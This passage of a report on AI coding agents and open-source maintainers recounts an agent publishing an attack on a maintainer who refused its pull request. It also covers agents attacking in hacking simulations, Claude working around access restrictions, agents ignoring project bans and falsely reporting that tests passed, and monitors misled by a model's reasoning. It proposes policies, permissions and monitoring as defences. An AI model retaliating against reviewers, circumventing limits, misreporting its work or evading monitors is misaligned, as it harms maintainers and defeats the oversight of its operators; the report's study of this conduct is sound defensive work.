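Stopping early may matter too. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October analyses, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks already under way almost never stopped. Mythos 5's growing confidence that its targets were fake fits this pattern. If disputes over code work the same way, an instruction that applies when the maintainer first refuses would help more than one that applies after an angry post.

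### From hacking exercises to a refused pull request

These rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary refusal will lead to an attack. In every scenario in AISI's study, the researchers told the agent to break into something and had switched off the safeguards that block hacking. An agent that fixes bugs isn't told to target anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues state that they have no evidence on how far their findings apply outside such hacking challenges.

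An agent on GitHub also has much less reason to think that a maintainer is imaginary. In every one of Anthropic's simulated hacking runs with a severely harmful action, the model had reasoned that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. If that belief leads to such actions, they should be far rarer on GitHub. The belief can occur in normal work, though. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

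MJ Rathbun's posts treated Shambaugh as a real person with a career and feelings, and justified the attack on him by calling him prejudiced. Motivated reasoning could also lead to this kind of justification, since an agent that wants its code merged can conclude that a reviewer is acting in bad faith about as easily as it can conclude that the reviewer is a character in an exercise. The hacking simulations didn't test whether agents conclude that someone is acting in bad faith, which is the more likely of the two conclusions in a code review.

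Agents can attack even when the stakes are low. In AISI's simulations, they did so over an unfinished task that involved only a piece of text in an exercise. Unlike in the 2025 experiments, nobody had threatened to replace them.

Normal safeguards might not help either. Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it tested them on, but they look for hacking, and a post about a maintainer's insecurity contains none. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode covers a wider range of actions and would have caught two of the three. These results don't show whether either classifier would stop an agent from publishing an insulting post on a blog that its operator had told it to write.

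The effect of a combative persona is the hardest to estimate from this evidence. AISI's exercise prompt included the advice "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", which is sensible when the obstacle is a computer. MJ Rathbun's persona file included "Don't stand down", which applies the same attitude to people. Testing a character-trained model is only a partial substitute for testing such a file, because character training changes the model itself, whereas an operator can rewrite a persona file in a minute.

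A direct experiment could use the same kind of simulator as AISI's. The agent would get a small, working fix taken from an old pull request, and a simulated maintainer would refuse it. It would have an account, a blog, email and web search, and a scheduler would wake it several times over the following simulated days, since an agent that is polite at first may not stay so. The researchers would vary three things:

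- *The persona file*: none, OpenClaw's default, or a combative one.
- *The goal*: find useful work, or get this patch merged.
- *The refusal*: a fault in the code, a rule that reserves the task for people, no reason, or an insult.

This gives 24 combinations. With 100 runs of each, every persona would have 800 runs, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hostile conduct from 1% to 3%. Detecting a difference between individual combinations would take many more runs, as would measuring anything as rare as one attack in a thousand refusals. If the combative persona did raise the rate, the researchers could remove its lines one at a time to find out which were responsible.

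Raters who didn't know an agent's persona would classify each action it took after the refusal as argument on the merits, repeated demands, coercive pressure, retaliation or deception. Counting only conditional threats would miss cases like the one at Matplotlib. Argument on the merits has its own category because treating all disagreement as hostility would favour agents that never point out a reviewer's mistake.

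The agents might still recognise that they are being tested. Researchers could make this less likely by mixing in many runs where the maintainer merges the patch or asks for a small change. They should report results separately for runs in which the agent said it suspected a test. They could also repeat the combative condition with an added line in the operator's instructions that tells the agent to accept a maintainer's refusal and move on. Opus 4.7's response to the user's note suggests that this line could have a large effect, but Opus 4.7 had no instruction against standing down.

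## Rules and limits that projects set for AI contributions

Maintainers decide who may submit changes to their project, on what conditions, and how to respond when someone disputes a refusal, though they can't edit a stranger's persona file or choose the model an agent runs on. They have written many such rules for AI contributions since 2025, mostly to deal with the number and quality of submissions. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) sorts maintainers' concerns about AI into seven areas, from slow reviews to uncertain copyright. Pressure on maintainers isn't among them. The closest is acting in bad faith for money, as when people invented vulnerabilities to collect curl's bug bounty.

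### What the written policies contain

Yang and colleagues found 37 projects with AI rules among GitHub's 800 most-starred repositories, and another 30 by following links from those. They read the rules as they stood in February 2026 and assigned each project a main approach, though 23 projects combined approaches. Forty of the 67 accept AI-assisted work on special conditions, such as disclosure. Fourteen hold that AI-generated code shouldn't enter the project at all, often because its copyright status is uncertain. The other 13 apply their ordinary quality standards, whatever tool the contributor used.

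Two later studies counted individual rules. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) searched 1,000 popular repositories. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended the search to 2,000 repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including LLVM and the Linux kernel.

| | Hora and Robbes, May 2026 | Hora and colleagues, September 2026 |
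|---|---|---|
| Policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Allow AI in code contributions | 78% | 83% |
| Discourage (May) or forbid (September) it | 22% | 15% |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 49% |
| Require substantial human involvement | 74% | 67% |

Hora and colleagues see no move toward restriction in these figures. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because the second sample includes less popular projects and the categories changed. In May, "discouraged" covered Mastodon, a social network whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI assistance, while the September category covers only outright prohibitions. Both studies detected a written AI policy in only about 12% of the popular repositories they searched.

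The high share of permissive policies is little evidence of how projects treat autonomous agents. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, a tool for Rust programmers, allow AI assistance but prohibit agents from opening pull requests on their own. Many other projects exclude such agents indirectly by requiring that a person understand the change.

Hora and colleagues recorded 188 countermeasures against AI slop in project policies. Closing pull requests was the most common, accounting for 91 of them (48.4%), though at most a third of the policies include it. Bans on users came next (39), followed by bans on autonomous agents (26). Only three countermeasures capped the number of pull requests, and three stopped them altogether. Projects therefore rely mainly on measures that somebody has to apply after a submission arrives, which saves less time than keeping it out of the queue.

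None of these three studies tested whether the rules work. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a comparison of six large organisations' policies, found that none had provisions to protect maintainers' workload. It also proposes an experiment in which researchers would send autonomous agents to repositories set up for testing, some with stricter rules than others, and measure misbehaviour, maintainers' time and code quality. The closest evidence so far is a study of 385 policies by Chen and colleagues, which Hora and colleagues cite. Projects that adopted a policy saw more disclosure and fuller review discussions. Maintainers who write a policy may also be paying more attention to reviews at the time, so the policy may not explain all of the change.

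### Whether agents read the rules

Some projects address agents directly, through the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file that many coding agents load when they start. Projects first used these files to explain how to build and test the code, and some now add rules of conduct. In its AGENTS.md, the JabRef project, which develops a program for managing references, forbids agents to "Automate the submission of code changes". In their contributing guide, the maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, ask unsupervised agents to stop and to update their memory so that they exclude the project in future.

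*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents follow such rules. The researchers asked four agents to fix 106 real issues from 49 repositories with AI rules. Each agent had to produce commits and a pull request description, but nobody submitted the pull requests. With the repositories unchanged, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, not counting files that load automatically. The researchers then tried quoting the rule in a file the agent loads at the start. Separately, they told agents which rule they had broken and asked them to correct their work. The table gives the range across the four agents.

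| What the rule asks | Obeyed unaided | Obeyed with the rule quoted | Obeyed after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't contribute AI-generated work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the AI truthfully | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

The last row rests on only nine or ten runs per agent. The first row has stronger support, and it suggests that a written ban does little to stop these agents from contributing. When shown the ban, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents never declined. After a correction that named the ban and asked it to withdraw, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution every time. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents readily follow instructions that add a step to their work but resist instructions to undo it.

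This is less encouraging than Anthropic's replays, in which a notice on a website stopped most of one model's attempts against the site. The difference may come from the task, since a model has good reason to treat "access not permitted" as a warning about breaking into a computer, whereas fixing a bug looks harmless and the user has asked for it. The test was also strict, because the agents wrote the contribution on their own machines and a user could still have read the ban and decided not to send it, though an autonomous agent may have no user to do this.

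Agents often fail to follow projects' rules even when told to look for them. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, gave agents 500 tasks from 12 projects, including Matplotlib, and checked their work against 823 rules from the projects' documentation. The agents were given the address of the rules and told to consult them first, but in 71% of runs they did not try to open them. Of eight kinds of rule, they obeyed those about AI contributions least often, in 15% or 21% of cases depending on the harness. When the researchers put all the rules in one local file, compliance with the rules about AI contributions rose to 27% or 31%.

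The same study found that Matplotlib alone had 167 mandatory rules that a program could check. Rules also conflict between projects. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one. A newcomer who misses a rule about AI has probably missed several others too, and may have meant no harm.

Disclosure and testing rules are worth putting where agents will load them, and a bot can reply once if a pull request omits something they require. For bans, Yang and colleagues recommend controls outside the agent, such as an automatic check that blocks the merge, a required human review, or a bot that closes pull requests from AI. Most of these controls work only if they can identify which pull requests come from agents.

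### Bans

QEMU, which lets one kind of computer run software written for another, declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". Its maintainers argue that the legal status of such code is unsettled. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes that code from a language model is "tainted" and requires written approval before anyone adds it. Zig's ban has more to do with recruiting, because its maintainers review pull requests partly to find future colleagues.

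A ban helps maintainers handle a large volume of AI submissions because they can close each one without checking whether the code is correct. It does nothing about poor code that people write themselves. The harm to honest newcomers depends on how widely the ban applies. A total ban excludes someone who used a model to understand an unfamiliar file, and exposes anyone whose writing resembles a model's to a false accusation that is hard to disprove. Senders can evade a ban by not disclosing AI use, and an agent can do so by using an ordinary-looking account and omitting the line that names it as co-author.

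Some evidence suggests that maintainers use these rules. In the study of pull requests flagged as slop, the reason maintainers gave most often for closing them was that they broke the AI policy. Zig's maintainers predicted "fewer violations" after moving from GitHub to Codeberg, a smaller site that doesn't promote AI tools in the same way.

A ban meant to avoid disputes can also start one, as it did at Matplotlib. But Shambaugh would have been in a worse position without a rule to cite, because his refusal would have looked like a personal preference.

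Many projects now ban only unsupervised agents. The maintainers of attrs, a Python library, accept "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw", and those of Starship, a tool for customising the command line, also name OpenClaw. This kind of ban adds almost no work for honest newcomers, who can comply by reading the change and submitting it themselves. It is the written rule most relevant to coercion, because if everyone followed it, a person would see each message to a maintainer before it went out. But the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun didn't want to hear about comments, and operators like that are unlikely to read a contributing guide.

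### Disclosure and responsibility

Rules that require contributors to disclose AI use help reviewers decide how closely to check a contribution. The maintainers of Spec Kit, a GitHub project for planning software with AI, say that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". Contributors usually have to disclose this in the pull request's description, sometimes in the commit message, and occasionally in both.

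Projects' rules for crediting AI differ so much that following one project's rule can break another's. RustPython wants contributors to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" and forbids "Co-authored-by", which some agents add by default. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, tell people to remove any tag naming a model as co-author. The Linux kernel asks for attribution, but recently dropped the requirement to name the model, to avoid giving AI companies free advertising.

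Disclosing AI use can also make reviewers less willing to accept a change. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 respondents how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. For a change that claimed to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52% were willing if a person had written it and 20% if an AI had. The real effect of the AI label is probably smaller, because the question about AI code always came second and specifically mentioned explanation by a human. Still, contributors who expect this reaction have a reason not to disclose AI use, and the records of flagged pull requests suggest that most senders don't disclose it. In the compliance experiment, some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been used, and GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek's model sometimes signed their work as Claude.

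Kornia, a computer vision library, tries to make it easier for contributors to be honest about using AI. They label their work "human-written", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated", and the maintainers acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong label. That seems sensible, although no study has tested whether it produces more honest answers. Deno's maintainers also promise no penalty for using AI, but they reject pull requests when they suspect that someone has hidden it. A newcomer who used no AI could therefore have her patch rejected because of her prose style.

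Rules about responsibility require more of contributors than labeling their AI use. Under the policy of CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of servers, "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer's question. LLVM requires contributors to review a model's output before anyone else does, and the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, expect contributors to be able to explain their changes without AI's help. These human-in-the-loop rules mainly address quality. They allow contributors to use a chatbot and learn from it, but not to relay a reviewer's questions to it.

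A relayer can get round them by asking the model for an explanation and rewording it. Requiring proof makes this harder. Contributors to Kornia must paste the log of the tests they ran on their own computers and cite an existing library that supports their method. But tests that run on the project's own machines are better evidence, because an agent can write a fake log as easily as a description. Yang and colleagues found agents reporting that all tests had passed when they hadn't run them.

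Some projects also restrict AI in conversation. The Jaeger project, which makes a tool for tracing requests through large systems, tells contributors that "Code review is a discussion between people, not bots". More than a quarter of the policies in the September survey forbid AI in comments or discussions, and about half as many permit it. A ban would exclude an agent that argues with reviewers, but it also burdens people who struggle to write in English. Directus, a content management system, eases that burden by letting contributors use AI to draft or translate what they want to say.

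A human-in-the-loop rule gives some protection against coercion, because a responsible person can delete an angry draft, but it doesn't stop an operator who wants to pressure a maintainer. The false accounts in the xz campaign were probably run by people, who would easily have complied with such a rule.

### Limits on what people may submit

Limits on pull requests apply whether or not contributors are honest about using AI. The mildest limit is a requirement to get approval before submitting code. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, requires contributors to get the team's agreement in an issue before they submit a significant change. PyTorch, a library for building AI models, requires every pull request to have an associated issue that somebody can act on. Maintainers can then reject an unwanted feature after reading a paragraph instead of a thousand lines of code. However,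 newcomers have to wait for an answer, and not getting one is already a common reason for people to give up. Agents can also write issues, so some of the backlog may move from pull requests to issues.

Caps limit how much of the queue one sender can occupy. Kilo Code, itself a coding agent, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open, especially if they are new. Jaeger puts newcomers' extra pull requests on hold or closes them, and DataFusion also sets limits. Caps have little effect on honest newcomers, who are unlikely to have four patches ready. In the hypothetical week of review above, a cap on each person worked better than a cap on the total. Nobody has published a comparison of a real project's queue before and after a cap. A sender can evade a cap by opening more accounts, but that takes more effort than omitting a disclosure.

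GitHub now lets projects enforce some of these limits automatically. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) reports that GitHub introduced settings in 2026 to turn pull requests off or restrict them to a project's collaborators. It later added lasting limits on the number of pull requests from people without write access, and projects can exempt contributors they trust. GitHub gave the rise in AI-assisted pull requests as one reason. These limits also stop agents that never open the contributing guide, and the experiments suggest that most agents never do.

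### Vouching and closure to outsiders

Ghostty asks newcomers to find a maintainer who will vouch for them before they submit a pull request. After that, they can submit more without asking again. The maintainers also block people who sent bad AI contributions and name them on a public list that other projects may consult. The software behind this system, Vouch, can share endorsements between projects.

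Vouching addresses both volume and quality, and uses personal judgement to identify committed contributors, who were once identified by their effort. Robles and German worry that a group that chooses its own newcomers may become less diverse, because people tend to form relationships with others like themselves. A capable person with no connections has to make an impression in discussions first. If projects share a list of offenders, one mistaken entry could shut a person out of several of them.

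Vouching, like Lamb's preference for known contributors, would have worked better against the hurried agent in the Mythos 5 test than against Jia Tan. With a vouching system, Collin's endorsement might have led other projects to trust Jia Tan too.

Some projects no longer accept pull requests from outsiders. The maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool, close them automatically. They described the policy as temporary, lasting "until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". PocketBase, a small database server, restricts pull requests to existing collaborators and invites others to post a link to their own fork.

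Other maintainers restrict outside code because they no longer need it. Robles and German looked at the AI policies of 209 projects and found five whose maintainers use agents heavily while restricting code from outsiders. OpenAI accepts code for Codex by invitation only. The web browser Ladybird takes no public pull requests, but its developers still want bug reports and testing. Swamp's developers and their agents write all its code. Symfony Language Tools has turned off pull requests but kept issues open. The fifth project is Ghostty, with its vouching system. The reasoning is that directing an agent often takes a maintainer less time than reviewing a stranger's fix, even if the stranger wrote every line by hand. Robles and German call the result a stewardship community, in which a small group writes the software and everyone else can report problems and discuss what it should do.

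This removes nearly all the work of reviewing outsiders' code. Users with unusual needs lose out because they can no longer improve their chances of getting a change by supplying a working patch, and can only ask for it. Newcomers lose the usual path to becoming maintainers. Robles and German point out that the damage may take years to show, because agents can keep a project active while only one or two people understand it. They suggest that projects deliberately train successors, but don't propose reopening pull requests to everyone.

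Closing a project to pull requests from strangers probably has opposing effects on coercion. Maintainers refuse fewer pull requests, so there are fewer occasions for a dispute like the one at Matplotlib, though an agent could still press a maintainer through issues, email or a blog. In the longer run, a closed project may end up with one tired maintainer and nobody to take over, which is the position Collin was in when Kumar and Ens started writing to him. No study has followed closed projects for long enough to test either effect.

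### Judging code regardless of its author

Many respectable maintainers hold a version of the view behind MJ Rathbun's demand, "Judge the code, not the coder", although the demand was part of an attack. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a collection of add-ons for the command line, write that they are "not interested in policing tooling" and care about accountability. At curl, contributors have the same obligations whether or not they used AI. Under this approach, maintainers don't need to detect AI use, and honest contributors have no reason to hide it. Users can also benefit from a correct fix regardless of who or what wrote it.

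Before starting a review, only 19% of the practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed apply the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change. One reason the others differ is that maintainers have limited time, and knowing the sender helps them choose what to read first. The size of a change also matters, even when the sender is trusted. When a member of the Node.js technical committee submitted 19,000 lines written with Claude Code, more than 80 developers petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions.

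The second reason is accountability, because maintainers want to know who will be responsible if merged code breaks. Showing that the code is correct doesn't resolve that question, or whether a beginner should have had the chance to write it.

Both reasons are good, but they support asking for evidence and an accountable person more than asking who wrote the code. The respondents' preferences are consistent with this. When a newcomer sends AI-written work, 82% would give a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, 81% to proper evidence of testing, and only 23% to an active GitHub profile. A newcomer can provide the first two on their first day. These are stated preferences, however, and an overloaded reviewer may still rely on the profile because checking it takes ten seconds.

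Who sent a contribution should matter when the project wants something other than code, such as a future maintainer or someone to answer questions next year. An agent has a much better claim to an ordinary review if it has a named operator who replies to reviewers.

Projects can also choose a response that does not fit their problem. Yang and colleagues warn that a team that merely has too many submissions may add AI rules when its ordinary standards would be enough, while one worried about copyright or responsibility may wrongly treat it as a quality problem. *You can contribute if you* (2026) similarly recommends that a community first identify what trouble AI is causing it, then choose its rules and how to enforce them.

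### When a sender disputes a refusal

Most policies contain little about what happens after a maintainer closes a pull request, apart from a possible ban. The advice below draws on studies of disputes between people and on the known cases, but no study has tested any of it on agents.

A closing message should give one reason that the sender can check, link to the rule, and state what would change the decision. A maintainer could write, "We keep this issue for people who are learning the project, so we won't accept a patch from an agent. There is nothing further to do here." People often start a dispute when they aren't given a reason, and a concrete alternative can calm it. The last sentence of the example is for the agent, since models in Anthropic's replays gave up more readily when they had an acceptable way to end the task. The effect may be small here because a maintainer can't give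 permission to stop on the operator's behalf.

If a submission fails a test and also looks AI-made, it is better to mention the failed test, because an honest contributor can act on that. Guessing at the contributor's motives only invites argument. Saved replies reduce the work. One respondent to Rahman and colleagues' survey now posts a single checklist on careless AI submissions instead of many separate comments, and considers this fairer to contributors and less exhausting. The maintainers of rqlite, a database, reserve the right to close slop without comment. This is even quicker, but the occasional honest newcomer won't learn what was wrong.

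When maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, suspect that a submission is automated, they label it "maybe automated", and it closes automatically after three days unless a real person responds. The maintainers don't have to prove anything, and a genuine contributor can keep the submission open with a short reply, though an agent could write that reply too.

*Locking.* One round of argument on the merits is reasonable, since the maintainer may have made a mistake. If the sender then repeats the demand without new evidence, the maintainer can lock the thread. The maintainer can lock it immediately if a comment contains a threat, someone's private information or a link to a personal attack. Locks usually end disputes between people. There is an extra reason to lock early with an agent, because every reply becomes input for its next step and may prompt another answer. But a lock would not have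 prevented the blog post about Shambaugh.

*Sharing or anonymising the decision.* At Matplotlib, the agent researched the maintainer who had closed its pull request. A team can have a second maintainer confirm a contested closure and post the decision as "the maintainers" or through a project bot. Attackers then have no obvious individual to write about. The team should keep a private record of who decided, so that an honest contributor can still complain about an unfair reviewer. Hiding the decision-maker works badly in small projects, where anybody can guess who it was, and it can't work for a sole maintainer.

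A maintainer who becomes a target should first tell the other maintainers and the project's moderators, and let one of them read and answer messages for a while. Someone should immediately save copies of everything, including the pull request's earlier versions, because a sender can replace them, as the agent in the Mythos 5 test did. Someone should also report the account to GitHub, which may be able to reach an operator whom the maintainers can't identify. If the maintainer receives threats or sees signs of stalking, they should also go to the police.

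If the attack is already public, one short statement from the project with a link to the full discussion is probably better than many replies. Shambaugh saw the most support for the agent where people were given a link only to its blog. Employers and close collaborators may also need a warning before a stranger writes to them. When the submission looks malicious, the software's distributors need to know too, since the xz accounts moved on from Collin to pressure Debian's developers.

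Solo maintainers have no teammates to do any of this for them. They could agree in advance with a maintainer of another project, or with a foundation that hosts their code, to step in for each other when asked. Collin might have found the complaints easier to ignore if a second person had read them first.

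## Constraints on agents and their operators

A project's rules apply only once an agent has reached the project, and most agents never open them. AI companies, operators and platforms can act earlier. Six constraints would cover most of what went wrong in the known cases:

1. *Accept refusals.* The agent treats a closed pull request as final unless a maintainer invites a revision.
2. *Get approval before writing about a reviewer.* A person reads any such text before it becomes public.
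3. *Use one declared account.* The agent has a single account, labelled as automated.
4. *Name a reachable operator.* The account's profile gives maintainers a working way to contact whoever is responsible.
5. *Limit open submissions.* For example, the agent has at most three pull requests waiting in any one project.
6. *Pass disputes to a person.* If someone accuses the agent of misconduct or harm, it stops and alerts its operator.

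Each of these constraints could go into the model's training, the operator's instructions, the permissions of the software that runs the agent, a monitoring system or a platform's account rules. Where a constraint is placed determines who can remove it.

### Training and published rules

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes closest to the constraints above. It requires an agent to stay within a scope agreed with its user, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause. If the agent can't finish a task within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. The agent must not hack, deceive or modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorise it.

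In one of the document's examples, a user is having trouble with a peer. The assistant may suggest what to say but must never contact the peer on its own. By the same logic, an agent whose pull request a maintainer has closed could draft a reply for its operator, but not start a campaign. OpenAI also rules out acting "as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as through vigilantism. MJ Rathbun presented its attack on Shambaugh as a stand against discrimination, but that would not exempt it from this rule. Nobody has established which company's model wrote the post.

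An operator can't switch these rules off with a persona file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and these rules are at its top level.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Operators may give Claude a persona, within limits that Anthropic sets, and Claude should be honest and considerate towards people it isn't working for, such as a maintainer who reviews its code. But Claude should treat any instructions in the maintainer's comments as information rather than as commands. This protects operators, since otherwise any stranger could take over an agent by leaving a comment. It also means that Claude decides how much weight to give a maintainer's request to stop, unless the operator has told it to obey such requests.

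Anthropic says it will probably publish more detailed guidance on autonomous work. A Lawfare article criticises Anthropic's constitution for leaving its implications for developers and end users "thinly specified" while Anthropic keeps ultimate authority. Maintainers are neither customers nor users, so the implications for them are even less clear.

Only the company can retrain a model that it hosts, so training is the hardest constraint for an operator to remove. However, training does not guarantee that a model will behave as intended. OpenAI's document tells models to act as if side effects are real, even when they are probably in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra still attacked in many of AISI's simulations. It usually recognised them as fake, but that makes no difference under OpenAI's rule.

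### Instructions and permissions

An operator can write all six constraints into an agent's instructions in a few minutes, and Anthropic's replays suggest that a direct prohibition from the user can work very well. But anyone who can edit the instructions can remove the constraints, and this may include the agent. MJ Rathbun's persona file ended with the line "This file is yours to evolve." An operator who wants a constraint to last should keep it in a file that the agent can read but not change.

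Permissions control what an agent can do, whereas instructions only tell it what it ought to do. An agent with no means of publishing can't post an attack, whatever it concludes about a reviewer. In a comment on Shambaugh's blog, a developer who signs as Curtis writes that when a text prompt is the only safety layer, "you don't have a firewall; you have a suggestion box." He is promoting a tool he is building, which makes an agent ask before every critical action, but his distinction between a prompt and an enforced limit is sound. He says the tool would have held the post about Shambaugh as a draft until the operator approved it.

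Having to ask for permission makes agents less useful. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, who writes for a security company, saying that OpenClaw without its claws is ChatGPT "with extra steps". This seems overstated for code review, because an agent that finds a bug, fixes it, runs the tests and drafts the pull request has done most of the work before it needs permission to publish anything. A more serious problem is that people stop reading what they approve. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can teach them to confirm everything. An operator would do better to require approval for only a few kinds of action, such as writing about a named person or posting on a site for the first time.

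### When Claude met a restriction

A restriction works only if the agent can't get the same result another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports a different kind of case, in which Claude submitted an invented tip through a police department's online form.

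Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and none of the cases involved code review. But a maintainer's refusal also blocks an agent from completing its task. In the URL-shortening case, Claude used a request the tool allowed to get a result the tool's limits were supposed to prevent, which is a warning for operators who rely on permissions. For example, an agent whose operator blocks its blog can still publish elsewhere if it is allowed to create new public repositories.

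Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't say how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred, so the report can't show how often Claude does this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, gives a rough figure for that model. Monitoring found that it circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of individual responses.

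An agent produces so many completions that it could circumvent restrictions repeatedly even at a very low rate. For example, an agent that wakes every 30 minutes and produces 20 completions each time produces 960 a day. At a rate of 0.01%, it would circumvent a restriction about once every ten days. The actual rate was lower, so this is an upper limit for an average workload. An agent whose pull requests maintainers keep refusing would meet more restrictions than average and might exceed that limit.

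Anthropic responded to its findings by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It did this even though it controls both the training and the instructions of its models.

### Monitoring

A monitor tracks an agent's actions and may intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An operator could use the same sequence for disputes with reviewers. According to Rijo, Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report. However, like the cyber classifiers, these systems screen for technical breaches, not personal attacks.

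Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that read MJ Rathbun's reasoning might likewise have accepted that the maintainer was prejudiced and that the public needed to know. It would be safer to show the monitor only the closing message and the draft post.

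Searching transcripts afterward can find past incidents but not prevent them, and it misses any incidents in transcripts that aren't searched. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which its models could also have reached the internet, and that set contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An AI company can search only its own models' transcripts, and MJ Rathbun's operator had divided the agent's work among several companies. The operator could have monitored all of that work but did very little monitoring.

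Outsiders have also tried to stop an agent directly. Two commenters on Shambaugh's blog report that people filled MJ Rathbun's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. An operator can avoid this by switching to another company's model. The string can also stop people from using Claude to investigate the agent, which may be why some of Shambaugh's conversations with chatbots about the case ended abruptly.

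### Account rules

GitHub can suspend an agent's account whatever model the agent runs on. GitHub's terms, which took effect in April 2026, define a machine account as one that a person sets up solely for automated tasks. That person must provide a valid email address and is responsible for what the machine does. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one. The terms also count anyone who directs an account's use as a user, so an operator can't avoid them by arguing that the agent used the account.

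GitHub's policies also cover some of the conduct in the Mythos 5 test. GitHub prohibits using the site to deliver malware, and ConductAtlas' *GitHub Acceptable Use Policies* lists a ban on spam and excessive automated bulk activity. But the account terms don't require machine accounts to have a public label or a contact address that maintainers can see, and holders of free accounts don't have to give a real name.

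Requiring an email address does little to stop an agent from opening more accounts. In the malicious package incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 couldn't sign up for email without a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it switched to a free disposable email service that the package library hadn't blocked. Phone number requirements delayed the model, but only at the services that had them.

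The table compares the six constraints with the rules from OpenAI and Anthropic discussed above, with two agent programs and with GitHub's terms.

| Constraint | AI companies' rules | Agent software | GitHub's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept refusals | Only indirectly, through OpenAI's agreed scope | Up to the operator | Not required |
| Approval before writing about a reviewer | Implied by OpenAI's example of the peer | Claude Code asks in manual mode; OpenClaw leaves it to the operator | Not required |
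| One declared account | Both companies restrict deception | Up to the operator | One free machine account, no public label |
| Reachable operator | Not covered | Up to the operator | An email address that only GitHub needs to have |
| Limited submissions | Not covered | Up to the operator | No set number, but no excessive bulk activity |
| Disputes go to a person | OpenAI requires approval to exceed the scope | Claude Code asks in manual mode; OpenClaw leaves it to the operator | Not required |

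Most of the items in the third column depend on the operator. A careful operator can already run an agent that meets all six constraints, but one as inattentive as MJ Rathbun's will meet few of them.

### An illustration: permitted actions for each state of a pull request

The constraint "accept refusals" is too vague for a program to enforce. The illustration below restates the constraints as specific rules for an agent that sends pull requests to projects its operator doesn't run.

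| State | The agent may | Only with the operator's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Fix failed tests, answer questions truthfully, send one reminder after a week | Ask anyone outside the discussion for support |
| Changes requested | Make the changes, or explain once why it can't | Dispute the same request again |
| Closed | Revise if a maintainer has invited it; otherwise record the reason, tell the operator and end the task | Post one comment with new evidence about the code |
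| Closed under policy | Record that the project doesn't want its work, tell the operator and end all tasks there | Nothing; the operator may write to the project personally |

Some rules apply in every state. The agent uses one account, doesn't email reviewers, and publishes nothing about them unless its operator has approved the text. An accusation of harm or misconduct freezes the pull request until the operator has looked at it.

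The program that runs the agent can block comments on closed pull requests without relying on the model's judgement, because GitHub records whether each one is open or closed. Telling a policy closure from other closures requires reading the maintainer's message, which a model may interpret as allowing it to continue. It is safer for the program to treat every closure as a policy closure until the operator says otherwise.

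Opening the Matplotlib pull request breaks none of these rules. But Shambaugh closed it with a message that the issue was for human contributors, which puts the pull request in the last row. The agent should then have made a note, told its operator and stopped. Researching Shambaugh, publishing the post and linking to it all break the rules. So does the apology, which should have come from the operator.

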